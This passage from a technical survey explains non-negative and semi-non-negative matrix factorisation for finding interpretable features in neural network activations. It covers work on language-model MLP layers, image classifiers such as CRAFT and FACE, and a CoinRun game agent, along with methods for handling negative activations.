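0.2 × √( (0.413 × 1.2) / (2 + 7.66 × 0.2) ) = 0.2 × √(0.50/3.53) ≈ 0.07

The table gives all eight coefficients.

| | "Tuesday" | "Paris" | "Tuesdays in Paris" | "Tuesday or Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of z₁ at the start | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
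| Amount of z₁ after the update | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| Amount of z₂ at the start | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Amount of z₂ after the update | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

The error drops from 5.0 to 1.7. "Paris" and "Tuesdays in Paris" started with identical coefficients, but "Tuesdays in Paris" now has nearly five times as much of the weekday-like feature, so the algorithm has begun to recover the difference that k-means lost. Since two features can fit this matrix exactly, later iterations could bring the error down to zero, though the resulting features may not be the original weekday and city columns.

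### Winner-take-all sparsity and rescaling

Shafran and colleagues add a winner-take-all step to this procedure. At every iteration they keep the largest entries of each feature by absolute value and set all the others to zero. They keep 1% of the entries for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and 5% for GPT-2, which has smaller layers. A feature can therefore involve about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 154 of the 3,072 in one of GPT-2 Small.

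A neuron whose weight in a feature has been set to zero can return to that feature later. The next least-squares step computes Z from A and Y, without using the old Z, and the neuron returns if its new weight is large enough. Under Lee and Seung's rule for Z, by contrast, a weight that reaches zero stays zero.

With this step, Ding and colleagues' proof also no longer guarantees that the error won't rise from one iteration to the next. In the worked example, keeping only the largest entry of each feature would turn z₁ into (2.29, 0, 0) and z₂ into (0, 0, 2.57), and the error with the starting coefficients would rise from 5.0 to 19.4. Neuron 2 would belong to no feature. The remaining weights aren't the best ones for the neurons that survive, because the least-squares fit included the deleted entries. The next Y update can remove some of the added error.

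The other addition is rescaling, which Shafran and colleagues use to stabilise training. Their appendix describes scaling each column of Y to length one and adjusting the matching column of Z so that ZY doesn't change. This can't be right in their layout, where a column of Y belongs to an input and has no matching column in Z. The operation does work on the rows of Y, where it rescales each feature and its coefficients inversely. Ding and colleagues show that this kind of rescaling doesn't affect their update rules. It also doesn't change which neurons survive the winner-take-all step, because it scales all of a feature's entries by the same factor. It does keep the meaning of λ consistent, because every diagonal entry of YYᵀ is then 1.

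### Starting points and convergence

Shafran and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of their random initialisation. In the main text, they draw Z from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and Y from a normal distribution, but in the appendix the two distributions are swapped. Only the appendix version can work as described. About half the draws from a normal distribution centred on zero are negative, and the multiplicative rule cannot correct a negative coefficient in Y. The coefficient would either stay negative or put a negative number under the square root. The starting values of Z matter much less. If the algorithm updates Z first, it overwrites them without using them.

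The factorisation was also tried with k-means and SVD initialisation. The table shows the number of iterations to convergence, averaged over all layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Start | Mean iterations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1,484 | 1,202 |
| SVD | 2,474 | 2,068 |
| Random | 3,325 | 2,975 |

k-means needed fewer than half as many iterations as the random start. But the spread within each row is almost as large as the mean, so the averages are a poor guide to how long any one layer will take. All three are far above the figure of about 100 iterations that Ding and colleagues give for their own, much smaller problems.

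The three starts led to features with similar scores on Shafran and colleagues' tests. This suggests that the features were of similar quality, but they may still have differed, since two different dictionaries can get the same average score. Ding and colleagues compared solutions directly in one case and found that repeated random starts of NMF gave very similar factors. Their data were 200 points in three dimensions, forming two parallel rods, which is a much smaller problem than finding a hundred features over thousands of neurons.

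Early in the project, Shafran and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets any negative coefficients to zero. It performed about as well as multiplicative updates, though they left a full comparison to later work. They kept multiplicative updates because these are simple and common in work on semi-NMF, but they suggest projected gradient descent for future work because it would make penalties easier to add and might perform better. A penalty on Y, for instance, only adds a term to the gradient, whereas a multiplicative rule needs a new derivation. Projected gradient descent can also set a coefficient to exactly zero and later make it positive again. However, it requires choosing a step size, and Lee and Seung warn that gradient methods are very sensitive to this choice.

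### Coding a new input

Semi-NMF has no encoder, so coding a new input with activations a means keeping the dictionary Z fixed and finding the non-negative y that minimises ‖a − Zy‖², a problem called non-negative least squares. The problem is convex because only y is unknown, and its solution is unique as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The Y update from training also solves it if Z stays fixed. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses non-negative least squares with NMF on image networks, learning the dictionary from crops of images and then coding whole images with it.

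The search accounts for overlap between features. If the features are again (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and the input equals the second, its dot products with them are 1 and 2, which would suggest that both are present. Non-negative least squares returns coefficients of 0 and 1. An SAE's encoder also computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature, but it learns its weights and thresholds during training, so it can partly correct for overlap. It applies the same correction to every input, whereas the search computes a new one for each.

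The larger the dictionary, the more computation the search needs relative to an SAE encoder. With d neurons and k features, the encoder needs about kd multiplications per input. Non-negative least squares needs the same number to compute Zᵀa, plus about k² for each step of the search if the analyst has computed ZᵀZ beforehand. For 100 features on a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder pass takes about 1.4 million multiplications and a search of 100 steps adds 1 million, so the total is less than double. If the dictionary had as many features as the layer has neurons, each step would take as many multiplications as a whole encoder pass, and the search would take about a hundred times as many as the SAE encoder. These comparisons count only arithmetic, and Shafran and colleagues don't report running times for the two methods.

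### Choosing k, and what limits it

The analyst can't choose k by minimising the error, because the lowest achievable error never rises when k increases. An extra feature can always have coefficients of zero. De Handschutter and colleagues note that in many applications people fix k in advance. Shafran and colleagues tried values of 100, 200, 300 and 400 and compared how well the resulting features matched their descriptions. Larger values usually gave better matches, but not in every layer. Shafran and colleagues suggest that using more features than a layer has meaningful concepts may do harm.

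Another way to choose k is to test how well the factorisation predicts missing values. *Fast And Versatile NMF*, a guide to a software package for the statistical language R, takes this approach. The analyst hides some entries of A, factorises the rest and checks how well ZY predicts the hidden ones. Predictions get worse if k is too small to capture real patterns or so large that the features fit noise. This guards against overfitting, but the k that predicts activations best may not give the most interpretable features.

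Shafran and colleagues kept k below 500 and write that larger values would need more engineering. Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation. For n inputs, each iteration of semi-NMF takes roughly 2dnk + 2nk² multiplications, plus smaller terms for computing ZᵀZ and inverting a k × k matrix. (Ding and colleagues' estimate for the Y update includes a term in n²k, but multiplying the matrices in a sensible order avoids it.) Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of multiplications when k is much smaller than d, and roughly quadruples it when k is much larger than d.

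More features also need more data. If k equals the number of inputs, NMF can reproduce A perfectly by making every input its own feature, with Z = A and Y = I, but the features then describe only single tokens. The data set for the main experiments had 200 sentences, probably a few thousand tokens, so a dictionary of several thousand features would have close to one feature per token. But adding data is difficult because each standard update uses the whole of A. The 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used for their SAEs, with 512 neurons each, would take up about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. SAEs don't need all the data at once because they train on small batches. Shafran and colleagues point to earlier work on scaling up NMF, but leave it to others to test whether their method works with thousands of features.

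Gillis and Kumar's result on exact factorisations implies that d + 1 features are always enough for plain semi-NMF to reconstruct any data from d neurons without error. With a larger dictionary, the reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of features to another. Choosing between them requires additional constraints, such as the winner-take-all step or a penalty on Y, rather than a faster computer.

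## Non-negative factors in image networks

Many image networks of the 2010s used ReLU, so their activations had no negative entries and NMF applied directly. ReLU also produces exact zeros, which the argument about parts relies on. Each image supplies many columns of A. A convolutional network, the standard type at the time, runs the same detectors at every position in the image, and one detector's outputs across all positions form a channel. A can therefore have one row per channel and one column per position, so that each column records how strongly every detector responds at one position. In the deepest convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph gives a 14 × 14 grid of positions, which makes 196 columns of 512 entries each.

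### Matching parts across photographs

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applies NMF to a classifier's activations on a set of photographs of the same kind of object. The method, Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), records one layer's activations for each photograph as a block of height × width × channels. It flattens each block so that every position becomes a column, puts the columns from all the photographs side by side, and runs NMF on the resulting matrix.

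Each row of Y then holds the amount of one feature at every position in every image. Splitting a row into one grid per image and enlarging each grid to the size of its image gives a heat map for each image. For example, the heat maps for an elephant-head feature should be bright over the head in each image that shows one.

Flattening discards the spatial arrangement. Shuffling the columns of A would shuffle the columns of Y in the same way and leave Z unchanged. Nothing in the factorisation favours compact regions, so when the heat maps are compact, the compactness must come from the activations. Some smoothness is unsurprising, though, because activations at neighbouring positions are computed from overlapping areas of the image.

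Collins and colleagues first increased k step by step on sets of photographs from the iCoseg benchmark, one of which had only five photographs. Each set shows the same subject on a single occasion. For a gymnast, one feature covered most of her body. Two features separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. DFF also found sensible parts in photographs of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, although neither is a class in ImageNet, the labelled dataset the classifier was trained on.

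They scored the heat maps by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the highlighted region and the hand-drawn one divided by the number in either. The table gives scores in percent for whole objects, with k = 1. The second row adds a step that fits the heat maps more closely to outlines in the image.

| Method | Elephants | Taj Mahal | Pyramids | Gymnast | Statue of Liberty |
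|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | 65 | 41 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| DFF, refined | 76 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 62 |
| Best earlier method | 75 | 91 | 57 | 94 | 94 |

DFF is far behind the earlier methods on three of the five sets, although Collins and colleagues call it comparable. With k = 1, NMF may also highlight the background instead of the object.

The scores for parts were lower. With three features on the elephants, DFF scored 46% for the back and head, 25% for the torso and 21% for the legs. Some of this is due to the scoring rule. A pixel counts as highlighted if its amount reaches the 75th percentile for that feature, so the highlighted region covers at least a quarter of all pixels. A part that fills 5% of the pixels therefore can't score above 5/25, or 20%, however well the feature locates it.

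PASCAL VOC 2007 is a harder test, with photographs of 20 kinds of object in varied surroundings. Here Collins and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and counted the box as correct if its IoU with a true box was above 50%. DFF was correct for 42.9% of photographs on average, or 43.5% with refinement, against 42.0% for the best earlier method. Without refinement, the results ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs.

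They also showed that the method needs little labelling. For cows and horses, they ran DFF with k = 3, looked at the heat maps for five of about 140 photographs, named the three features and applied those names to the rest. After refinement, the scores for cows were 45% for heads, 59% for necks and torsos, and 25% for legs. A supervised method with built-in assumptions about the size and layout of parts got 42%, 61% and 31%. On horses, DFF scored lower than the supervised method for all three parts.

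On iCoseg, values of k from 3 to 5 gave the best match with hand-drawn parts, but the best k depends partly on how finely the annotators had divided the objects. For motorbikes, two of the three features matched "wheel". In the heat maps, one covered the tops of wheels and the other the bottoms, which the annotators hadn't labelled separately. With k = 4, a feature for people appeared, because people are in 60% of the motorbike photographs.

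DFF's scores measure where a pattern of activations occurs. They don't test whether the classifier uses that pattern, since later layers could ignore it.

### Groups of neurons for a single image

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to show what a layer of GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1) computes on one image. They paired each channel with a synthetic image that activates it strongly, so a viewer sees a floppy ear or a dog's snout instead of an index number. But a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, far too many to look through.

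NMF reduces the activations to a few groups. Each group has a pattern over channels, which a synthetic image can illustrate, and a heat map over the photograph. The interface can also estimate how much a group contributes to a class such as "Labrador retriever". It multiplies each activation in the group by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation, then adds the results. For example, if a group consists of activations of 2 and 1, and the score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second, the group contributes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

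This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly. Olah and colleagues acknowledge evidence that many such attribution methods are unreliable, and they trust theirs most between adjacent layers, where the relation is close to linear.

They treat the number of groups as a trade-off between preserving information and keeping the display readable, and the code released with the article makes six groups by default. They fit the groups to one image at a time and warn that the same groups would not work well on another. Groups from different images are therefore not matched to each other, so if two photographs each produce a group that looks like a dog's snout, the two groups may be different directions in activation space.

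Olah and colleagues preferred NMF because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful than those they got without the sign constraint, even though the constraint makes the reconstruction less efficient. They report this from experience, without measurements, so it is weak evidence that the constraint improves the groups. They also suggest factorising other quantities. Factorising attributions, for example, would favour groups that influenced the output over groups that were merely active.

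### Editing a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied that idea to a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character has to get past buzzsaws and enemies to collect a coin. The network takes one frame at a time as input and outputs a choice of action and a value, roughly its estimated probability of completing the level. Hilton and colleagues studied the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the others.

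They first ran NMF on the activations from a few thousand frames, with k = 16, and labelled each feature by looking at the patches of the game where it was most active. Some labels were simple, such as "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle", while others were less so, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen". The game paints the character's speed into the top left corner of each frame as shades of grey, and the coin feature also responds strongly to that corner when the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so position could separate the two meanings, but factorising flattened activations doesn't use position.

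Factorising attributions worked better when k was small. Hilton and colleagues computed the attributions by raising the layer's activations from zero to their actual levels in small steps and adding up each activation's effect on the value function's output. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive parts and the sizes of the negative parts into separate columns before running NMF. With k = 4, the features were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right.

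To test a feature, they removed its direction v from the activations that reach the next layer:

a′ = a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

Here a holds the activations at one position. In practice they built the subtraction into the next layer's weights. If the buzzsaw feature is labelled correctly, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage it failed, by cause.

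| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The first edit made failures from buzzsaws more than 30 times as common and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged. The second edit also increased failures from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around. These results support the labels much more strongly than a plausible heat map would, because the effect of each edit could be predicted from the labels.

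The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisible buzzsaws did. Repeated edits raised this to around 50% before they began to damage the agent's other abilities. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network also detects buzzsaws in ways their feature doesn't capture.

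It's also unclear how much NMF contributed. Hilton and colleagues report that their NMF directions were close to "one-hot", with nearly all the weight on a single channel, so removing a feature was almost the same as deleting a channel. NMF had selected which channels to look at. The experiment provides little evidence about whether NMF can separate concepts that share channels, which is the harder problem that polysemantic neurons pose.

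How readable the features were depended heavily on the network. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each of several numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and two researchers rated eight features from each agent. On average they judged 20% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The factorisation was the same throughout, so NMF doesn't make all activations look meaningful. The ratings were rough, though. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the two researchers' scores were 52.5% and 8.75%. The displays also contained some clues to the number of levels, and Hilton and colleagues describe the results as mainly illustrative.

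The features are also fitted to typical frames, so they sometimes miss a large part of the attribution on unusual ones. The interface shows the missing part as a separate residual. Hilton and colleagues suggest this happens because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on Z. This matters for explaining failures, which may come from those rare frames.

### Explaining why a classifier chose a class

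Other researchers used NMF to explain a classifier's decisions about one class at a time, and they call the features concepts. An earlier method, ACE, cut images into segments and clustered their activations, so each segment could belong to only one concept. Zhang and colleagues developed ICE, which replaced the clustering with NMF to allow mixtures of concepts.

Fel and colleagues object that ICE ties concepts to locations, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. It isn't obvious why this should happen. If A has one column per position, as in DFF, the factorisation doesn't use where each column came from, so it would separate grass at the top from grass at the bottom only if the network's activations differed between them.

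CRAFT, their alternative, collects the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes crops from these images, enlarges each one to full size and runs it through the network. It then averages each channel over all positions, so each crop becomes one column of A. NMF with k = 25 gives the features.

For the class "chain saw", the most important features seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of a chain saw, and a user may well want to know that the classifier responds to them. In another example, the network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential features were "dirt" and "ski pants", apparently because photographs of shovels often show people clearing snow.

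Averaging over positions loses the location of each feature. CRAFT recovers it by calculating how a small change to each pixel would change the feature's coefficient, which again gives a heat map for each feature. This calculation takes extra mathematics because the coefficient comes from numerical optimisation rather than a formula.

Some features mix several things. Fel and colleagues think this happens because a classifier brings images of the same class closer together from layer to layer, until it can separate the classes at the end. To split a mixed feature, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it, takes their activations from an earlier layer, and runs NMF again on those to get sub-features.

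CRAFT also ranks the features by their effect on the output. It multiplies the 25 coefficients by random numbers m₁, …, m₂₅ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the class score S. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of each feature:

Tᵢ = E[Var(S | every m except mᵢ)] / Var(S)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only mᵢ varies. If S = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If S = m₁m₂, so that each feature matters only when the other is present, both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two features.

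Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on 100,000 ImageNet images by removing or restoring features in order of importance. The class score changed faster when features were ordered by Sobol indices than by TCAV, an older gradient-based measure. The features therefore affect the output, some much more than others. But the Sobol indices also outperformed TCAV when the features came from PCA or two other factorisations, so the result supports the ranking method but is not evidence for non-negativity.

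As a control, CRAFT was also run on a network with random weights. The features for "chain saw" then mostly reflected colour, so the engine and blade features found in the trained network depended on what it had learned.

### Tests with people

Fel and colleagues ran two kinds of human study. In the first, participants recruited online tried to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, they saw five images with the classifier's prediction and an explanation, then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

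The first of three tasks involved a husky-wolf classifier with a hidden bias, the second involved leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third involved confusing cases of two fox species.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best method using heat maps alone | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

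On images of huskies and wolves, people given CRAFT explanations correctly predicted the classifier's output 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people given no explanation. Much of this gain remained when people saw only examples of each concept, without the heat maps. On leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heat maps. On foxes, none of the methods helped, and people given CRAFT explanations did worse than those given none.

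The groups that saw CRAFT or ACE had only 22 to 32 people each. The scores for the other conditions appear to come from an earlier study with the same design, so people probably weren't randomly assigned across all the rows of the table. The study supports CRAFT as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from NMF, because ACE and CRAFT also differ in how they cut up images, find concepts and rank them.

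The second study tested whether the concepts were coherent. Participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different concept than the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 participants who worked in machine learning were right 70% of the time, and the 37 others 61%.

With sub-features, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the second increase was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted better with examples of a sub-feature or of its parent, both groups chose the sub-feature about three times in four. So people can usually see that the crops for one concept belong together, but they might still be unable to name what the crops share. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label.

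### Reconstructions that change the answer

NMF fits its features to keep the squared error low, but the classifier may depend on something that hardly affects this error. Suppose three channels have activations (10, 8, 0.5), and the classifier picks class 1 over class 2 whenever the third activation is greater than 0.25. It picks class 1 here. Reconstructing the activations as (10, 8, 0) loses only 0.15% of their squared length but changes the answer to class 2.

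Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this happens in practice. They took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations just before its final layer with the reconstruction ZY, and had the final layer classify the images again. With CRAFT, only 40% of images in the class "train" kept the correct label. In such a case the features may be easy to read, but they leave out information the classifier needed.

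FACE adds a second term to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

½‖A − ZY‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the set of class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and q is the set it computes from the reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q) over all classes. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. Multiplicative updates can't handle this term because it depends on the classifier, so Bhusal and colleagues use projected gradient descent.

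FACE kept all the correct labels for every class in this test. The next table shows averages for ResNet-34 over ten ImageNet classes, with k = 25. The deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as one removes features in order of importance, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
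| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE has the lowest error but the highest divergence, which shows that a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee similar predictions. FACE's divergence is only slightly lower than CRAFT's here, but the gap is larger with another network, MobileNetV2, where FACE has 0.221 and CRAFT has 0.400.

FACE does well on divergence, as expected, because it minimises divergence directly. Bhusal and colleagues cite a theorem that the differences in probability, added up over all classes, can't exceed the square root of twice the divergence. For a divergence of 0.22 this limit is 0.66, where 2 would mean complete disagreement, so the predictions could still change by a fairly large amount. The weight λ also needs tuning. On ImageNet and COCO, another collection of photographs, a value as small as 10⁻⁵ clearly improved faithfulness scores, while values of 1,000 or more made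 them sharply worse.

The new term depends only on the product ZY, so it can't help choose between sets of features that give the same reconstruction.

For a hair-colour classifier, CRAFT's top feature for grey hair highlighted the hair, while FACE's highlighted the face. Bhusal and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on facial features. That may be right, since older faces and grey hair tend to go together, but checking it would take an intervention like the one on the CoinRun agent, such as changing the face while leaving the hair alone. They ran no study with people, and they note that FACE's extra term may affect how easily people can interpret the features.

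Bhusal and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 50 and found little improvement above 25. This suggests that about 25 features are enough to preserve a classifier's decisions about one class. The layer may contain more features than that, since most of what it represents may be irrelevant to that class or hardly vary within it.

Factorising one class at a time also weakens the argument that the factorisation is unique. Anything that nearly all images of the class share can be spread over several features, like the torso in Donoho and Stodden's stick figures. The procedure is therefore least able to isolate what all chain saws have in common, which may matter most for recognising one.

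Factorising each class separately also doesn't produce a single list of the network's features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so running CRAFT on each would give 25,000 features, at 25 per class. Many would presumably be near-duplicates, such as grass in photographs of cows and grass in photographs of golf balls, and CRAFT has no step for identifying which features are the same direction. A single list would require fitting one dictionary to inputs of every kind. That dictionary would probably need far more than 25 features, and the human studies on individual classes don't show whether people could still interpret them.

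## Activations with negative entries

Most current language models use nonlinear functions other than ReLU, so their activations have negative entries, which are small in some models and large in others. To factorise these activations, an analyst has to change the activations, change the model, or drop NMF's sign constraint on Z.

### Where negative values come from

GELU and SiLU are smooth replacements for ReLU:

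GELU(x) = x Φ(x)

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Both functions are close to x when x is large and positive, and close to zero when x is large and negative. In between they dip below zero, GELU to a minimum of about −0.17 at x = −0.75 and SiLU to about −0.28 at x = −1.28. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, so none of its MLP activations can be lower than about −0.17.

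Llama and Gemma have gated MLP layers, which multiply each neuron by a second signal:

a = σ(W_K h) ⊙ (W_U h)

The function σ is SiLU in Llama and GELU in Gemma, and W_U is another matrix of learned weights. The second signal doesn't pass through a nonlinear function, so it can take any value. If σ gives 4 and the second signal is −3, the activation is −12. If σ gives −0.2 and the second signal is −5, the activation is 1.

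Shafran and colleagues leave the gate out of their formula for an MLP layer and mention it in a footnote. The gate matters for building A because W_V acts on the product of the gate signal and the layer's other hidden signal. A must therefore contain that product for an analyst to pass a feature through W_V and see what it adds to the residual stream.

The entries of residual-stream vectors have no preferred sign. Each vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier layers, and nothing keeps its entries from being negative, even in a network whose neurons all use ReLU.

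### What a negative activation does

An MLP layer scales each neuron's column of W_V by the neuron's activation, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of that column from the residual stream. If adding the column raises the model's score for the names of weekdays, a negative activation lowers that score. A GELU neuron can subtract at most 0.17 times its column, but a gated neuron can have large positive or negative activations.

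Small negative values can still contribute a lot to the length of an activation vector if there are many of them. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If all of them were at −0.17 on the same input, the activation vector would have length 0.17 × √3,072, or about 9.4, the same as if one neuron had an activation of 9.4 and the rest were at zero.

This is the most extreme case, and a rough calculation gives more moderate results. If the inputs to GELU follow a standard normal distribution, half of the activations are negative, but they account for only 1.9% of the squared length of the activation vector, on average. If the mean of the inputs falls to −1, 84% of the activations are negative and their share rises to about 17%. The small negative values therefore matter more in a layer where few neurons are strongly active. In a gated layer, negative activations account for half of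 the squared length if the second signal is symmetric around zero and independent of the gate. Real layers may not follow these distributions, so the figures only show how much the share can vary.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) criticises a related assumption, common in research on how language models handle grammar, that a neuron carries a signal only when its pre-activation (the input to its nonlinear function) is positive. This is correct for ReLU, but the paper argues that researchers uncritically applied it to models that don't use ReLU. ReLU gives zero for pre-activations of −0.75 and −3, whereas GELU gives −0.17 and −0.004, so the difference can in principle affect later layers.

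In a gated layer, the sign of an activation is partly arbitrary. Flipping the signs of one neuron's row of W_U and its column of W_V leaves the layer's output unchanged but flips the sign of every entry in that neuron's row of A. A method that treats positive and negative entries differently can therefore find different features in two networks that compute the same function.

### Five treatments of one small matrix

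The toy matrix of weekdays and cities has two negative entries, both for neuron 2. Its columns are "Tuesday" (2, 1, 0), "Paris" (1, −2, 3), "Tuesdays in Paris" (3, −1, 3) and "Tuesday or Friday" (4, 2, 0).

An analyst could make these activations non-negative by clipping them at zero, by adding a constant, or by splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative copy. Semi-NMF leaves the activations unchanged and allows negative weights in the features. Convex NMF does the same but also requires each feature to be a non-negative combination of the data columns. The table shows each method's result with two features, rescaled so that the largest entry is 1.

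| Treatment | Weekday-like feature | City-like feature | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the features used to build A) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.3, −0.7, 1) | 0 |
| Clipping, then NMF | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) | 6.8 |
| Adding 2, then NMF | Anything from (1, 0.7, 0.3) to (1, 0.9, 0) | (0.7, 0, 1) | 0.4 |
| Splitting, then NMF | (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, −0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Semi-NMF | (1, 0.5, 0), among others | (0.3, −0.7, 1), among others | 0 |
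| Convex NMF | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.3, −0.7, 1) | 0 |

### Clipping

Clipping replaces every negative entry with zero. In the toy matrix, this removes 5 of the 58 units of squared length before the factorisation. After clipping, the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Paris" also no longer add up to the vector for "Tuesdays in Paris". Their sum is (3, 1, 3), but the phrase's vector is (3, 0, 3), so two features can no longer fit the data exactly. NMF reconstructs neuron 2's activation on that phrase as 0.6, when the true activation was −1.

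The city feature is still recognisable, but it no longer includes neuron 2. Anyone who used it to study the layer's output would miss that the layer subtracts neuron 2's column for cities. If neuron 2 had the opposite sign, clipping would remove it from the weekday feature instead.

Ecco, a software library for visualising language models, clips activations by setting negative values to zero before running NMF. According to a comment in its code, GPT-2 has some negative values because GELU allows small ones. Clipping may do little harm in GPT-2, depending on how much of the activations' squared length comes from negative entries. In a gated layer, it could remove about half of the layer's activity.

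Some work on image networks also uses clipping. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) used NMF and PCA to find out which concepts adversarial attacks (small changes to an image that make a classifier give a wrong answer) alter in five networks. They applied a ReLU to the activations before NMF. This can change the activations only in MobileNetV3, where the chosen layer ends in hard-swish, which can go down to −0.375. In the other four networks, the chosen layer already ends in a ReLU.

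Mikriukov and colleagues also decompose the changes that attacks make to the activations. An attack raises some activations and lowers others, so these changes have both signs even in a ReLU network, and setting the negative values to zero would leave only the increases.

### Shifting by a constant

Adding a constant keeps all the differences between entries. With 2 added everywhere, the toy columns become (4, 3, 2), (3, 0, 5), (5, 1, 5) and (6, 4, 2). The reconstruction error is much lower than with clipping, but the features are worse. The two features also have to represent the extra (2, 2, 2) in every input, and neither matches the original weekday or city feature.

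The weekday-like feature also isn't unique. Because the shift has moved the weekday phrases away from zero, the feature can vary without changing the error. With more features, NMF could represent the constant as a separate feature, but it could also spread the constant over several, like the torso in Donoho and Stodden's stick figures.

In GPT-2, adding 0.17 to every neuron's activation removes all negative entries, but it also adds a constant vector of length 9.4 across the 3,072 neurons on every input. In a gated layer, the shift has to match the magnitude of the most negative entry in the data, so one extreme token can determine the shift for all the others.

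Subtracting each neuron's minimum from its activations is less drastic, and it guarantees at least one zero in every row. However, zero then means that the neuron is at its lowest activation, while the argument that NMF finds parts depends on zero meaning that the neuron contributes nothing.

### Splitting each neuron in two

Splitting gives each neuron two rows, one for its positive values and one for the sizes of its negative values. Neuron 2 becomes (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1, 0). Subtracting the second row from the first recovers the original, but the matrix has twice as many rows. Hilton and colleagues did something similar for the CoinRun agent, but they split attributions into separate columns.

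After NMF, the analyst subtracts each feature's weights on the negative copies of the neurons from its weights on the positive copies, so the city feature in the table keeps its negative weight on neuron 2. Reversing a neuron's sign only swaps its two rows, so it does not harm the factorisation.

The fit is still not exact, because the two copies can't cancel each other. In "Tuesdays in Paris", the weekday part adds 1 to neuron 2 and the city part subtracts 2, which leaves −1. Adding the two original features would put 1 in the positive copy and 2 in the negative copy, but the split data have 0 and 1. A third feature can make the fit exact, but it can simply represent the whole phrase "Tuesdays in Paris". So splitting may lead NMF to learn combinations as separate features when concepts have opposite effects on the same neuron.

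### Adding a ReLU to the model

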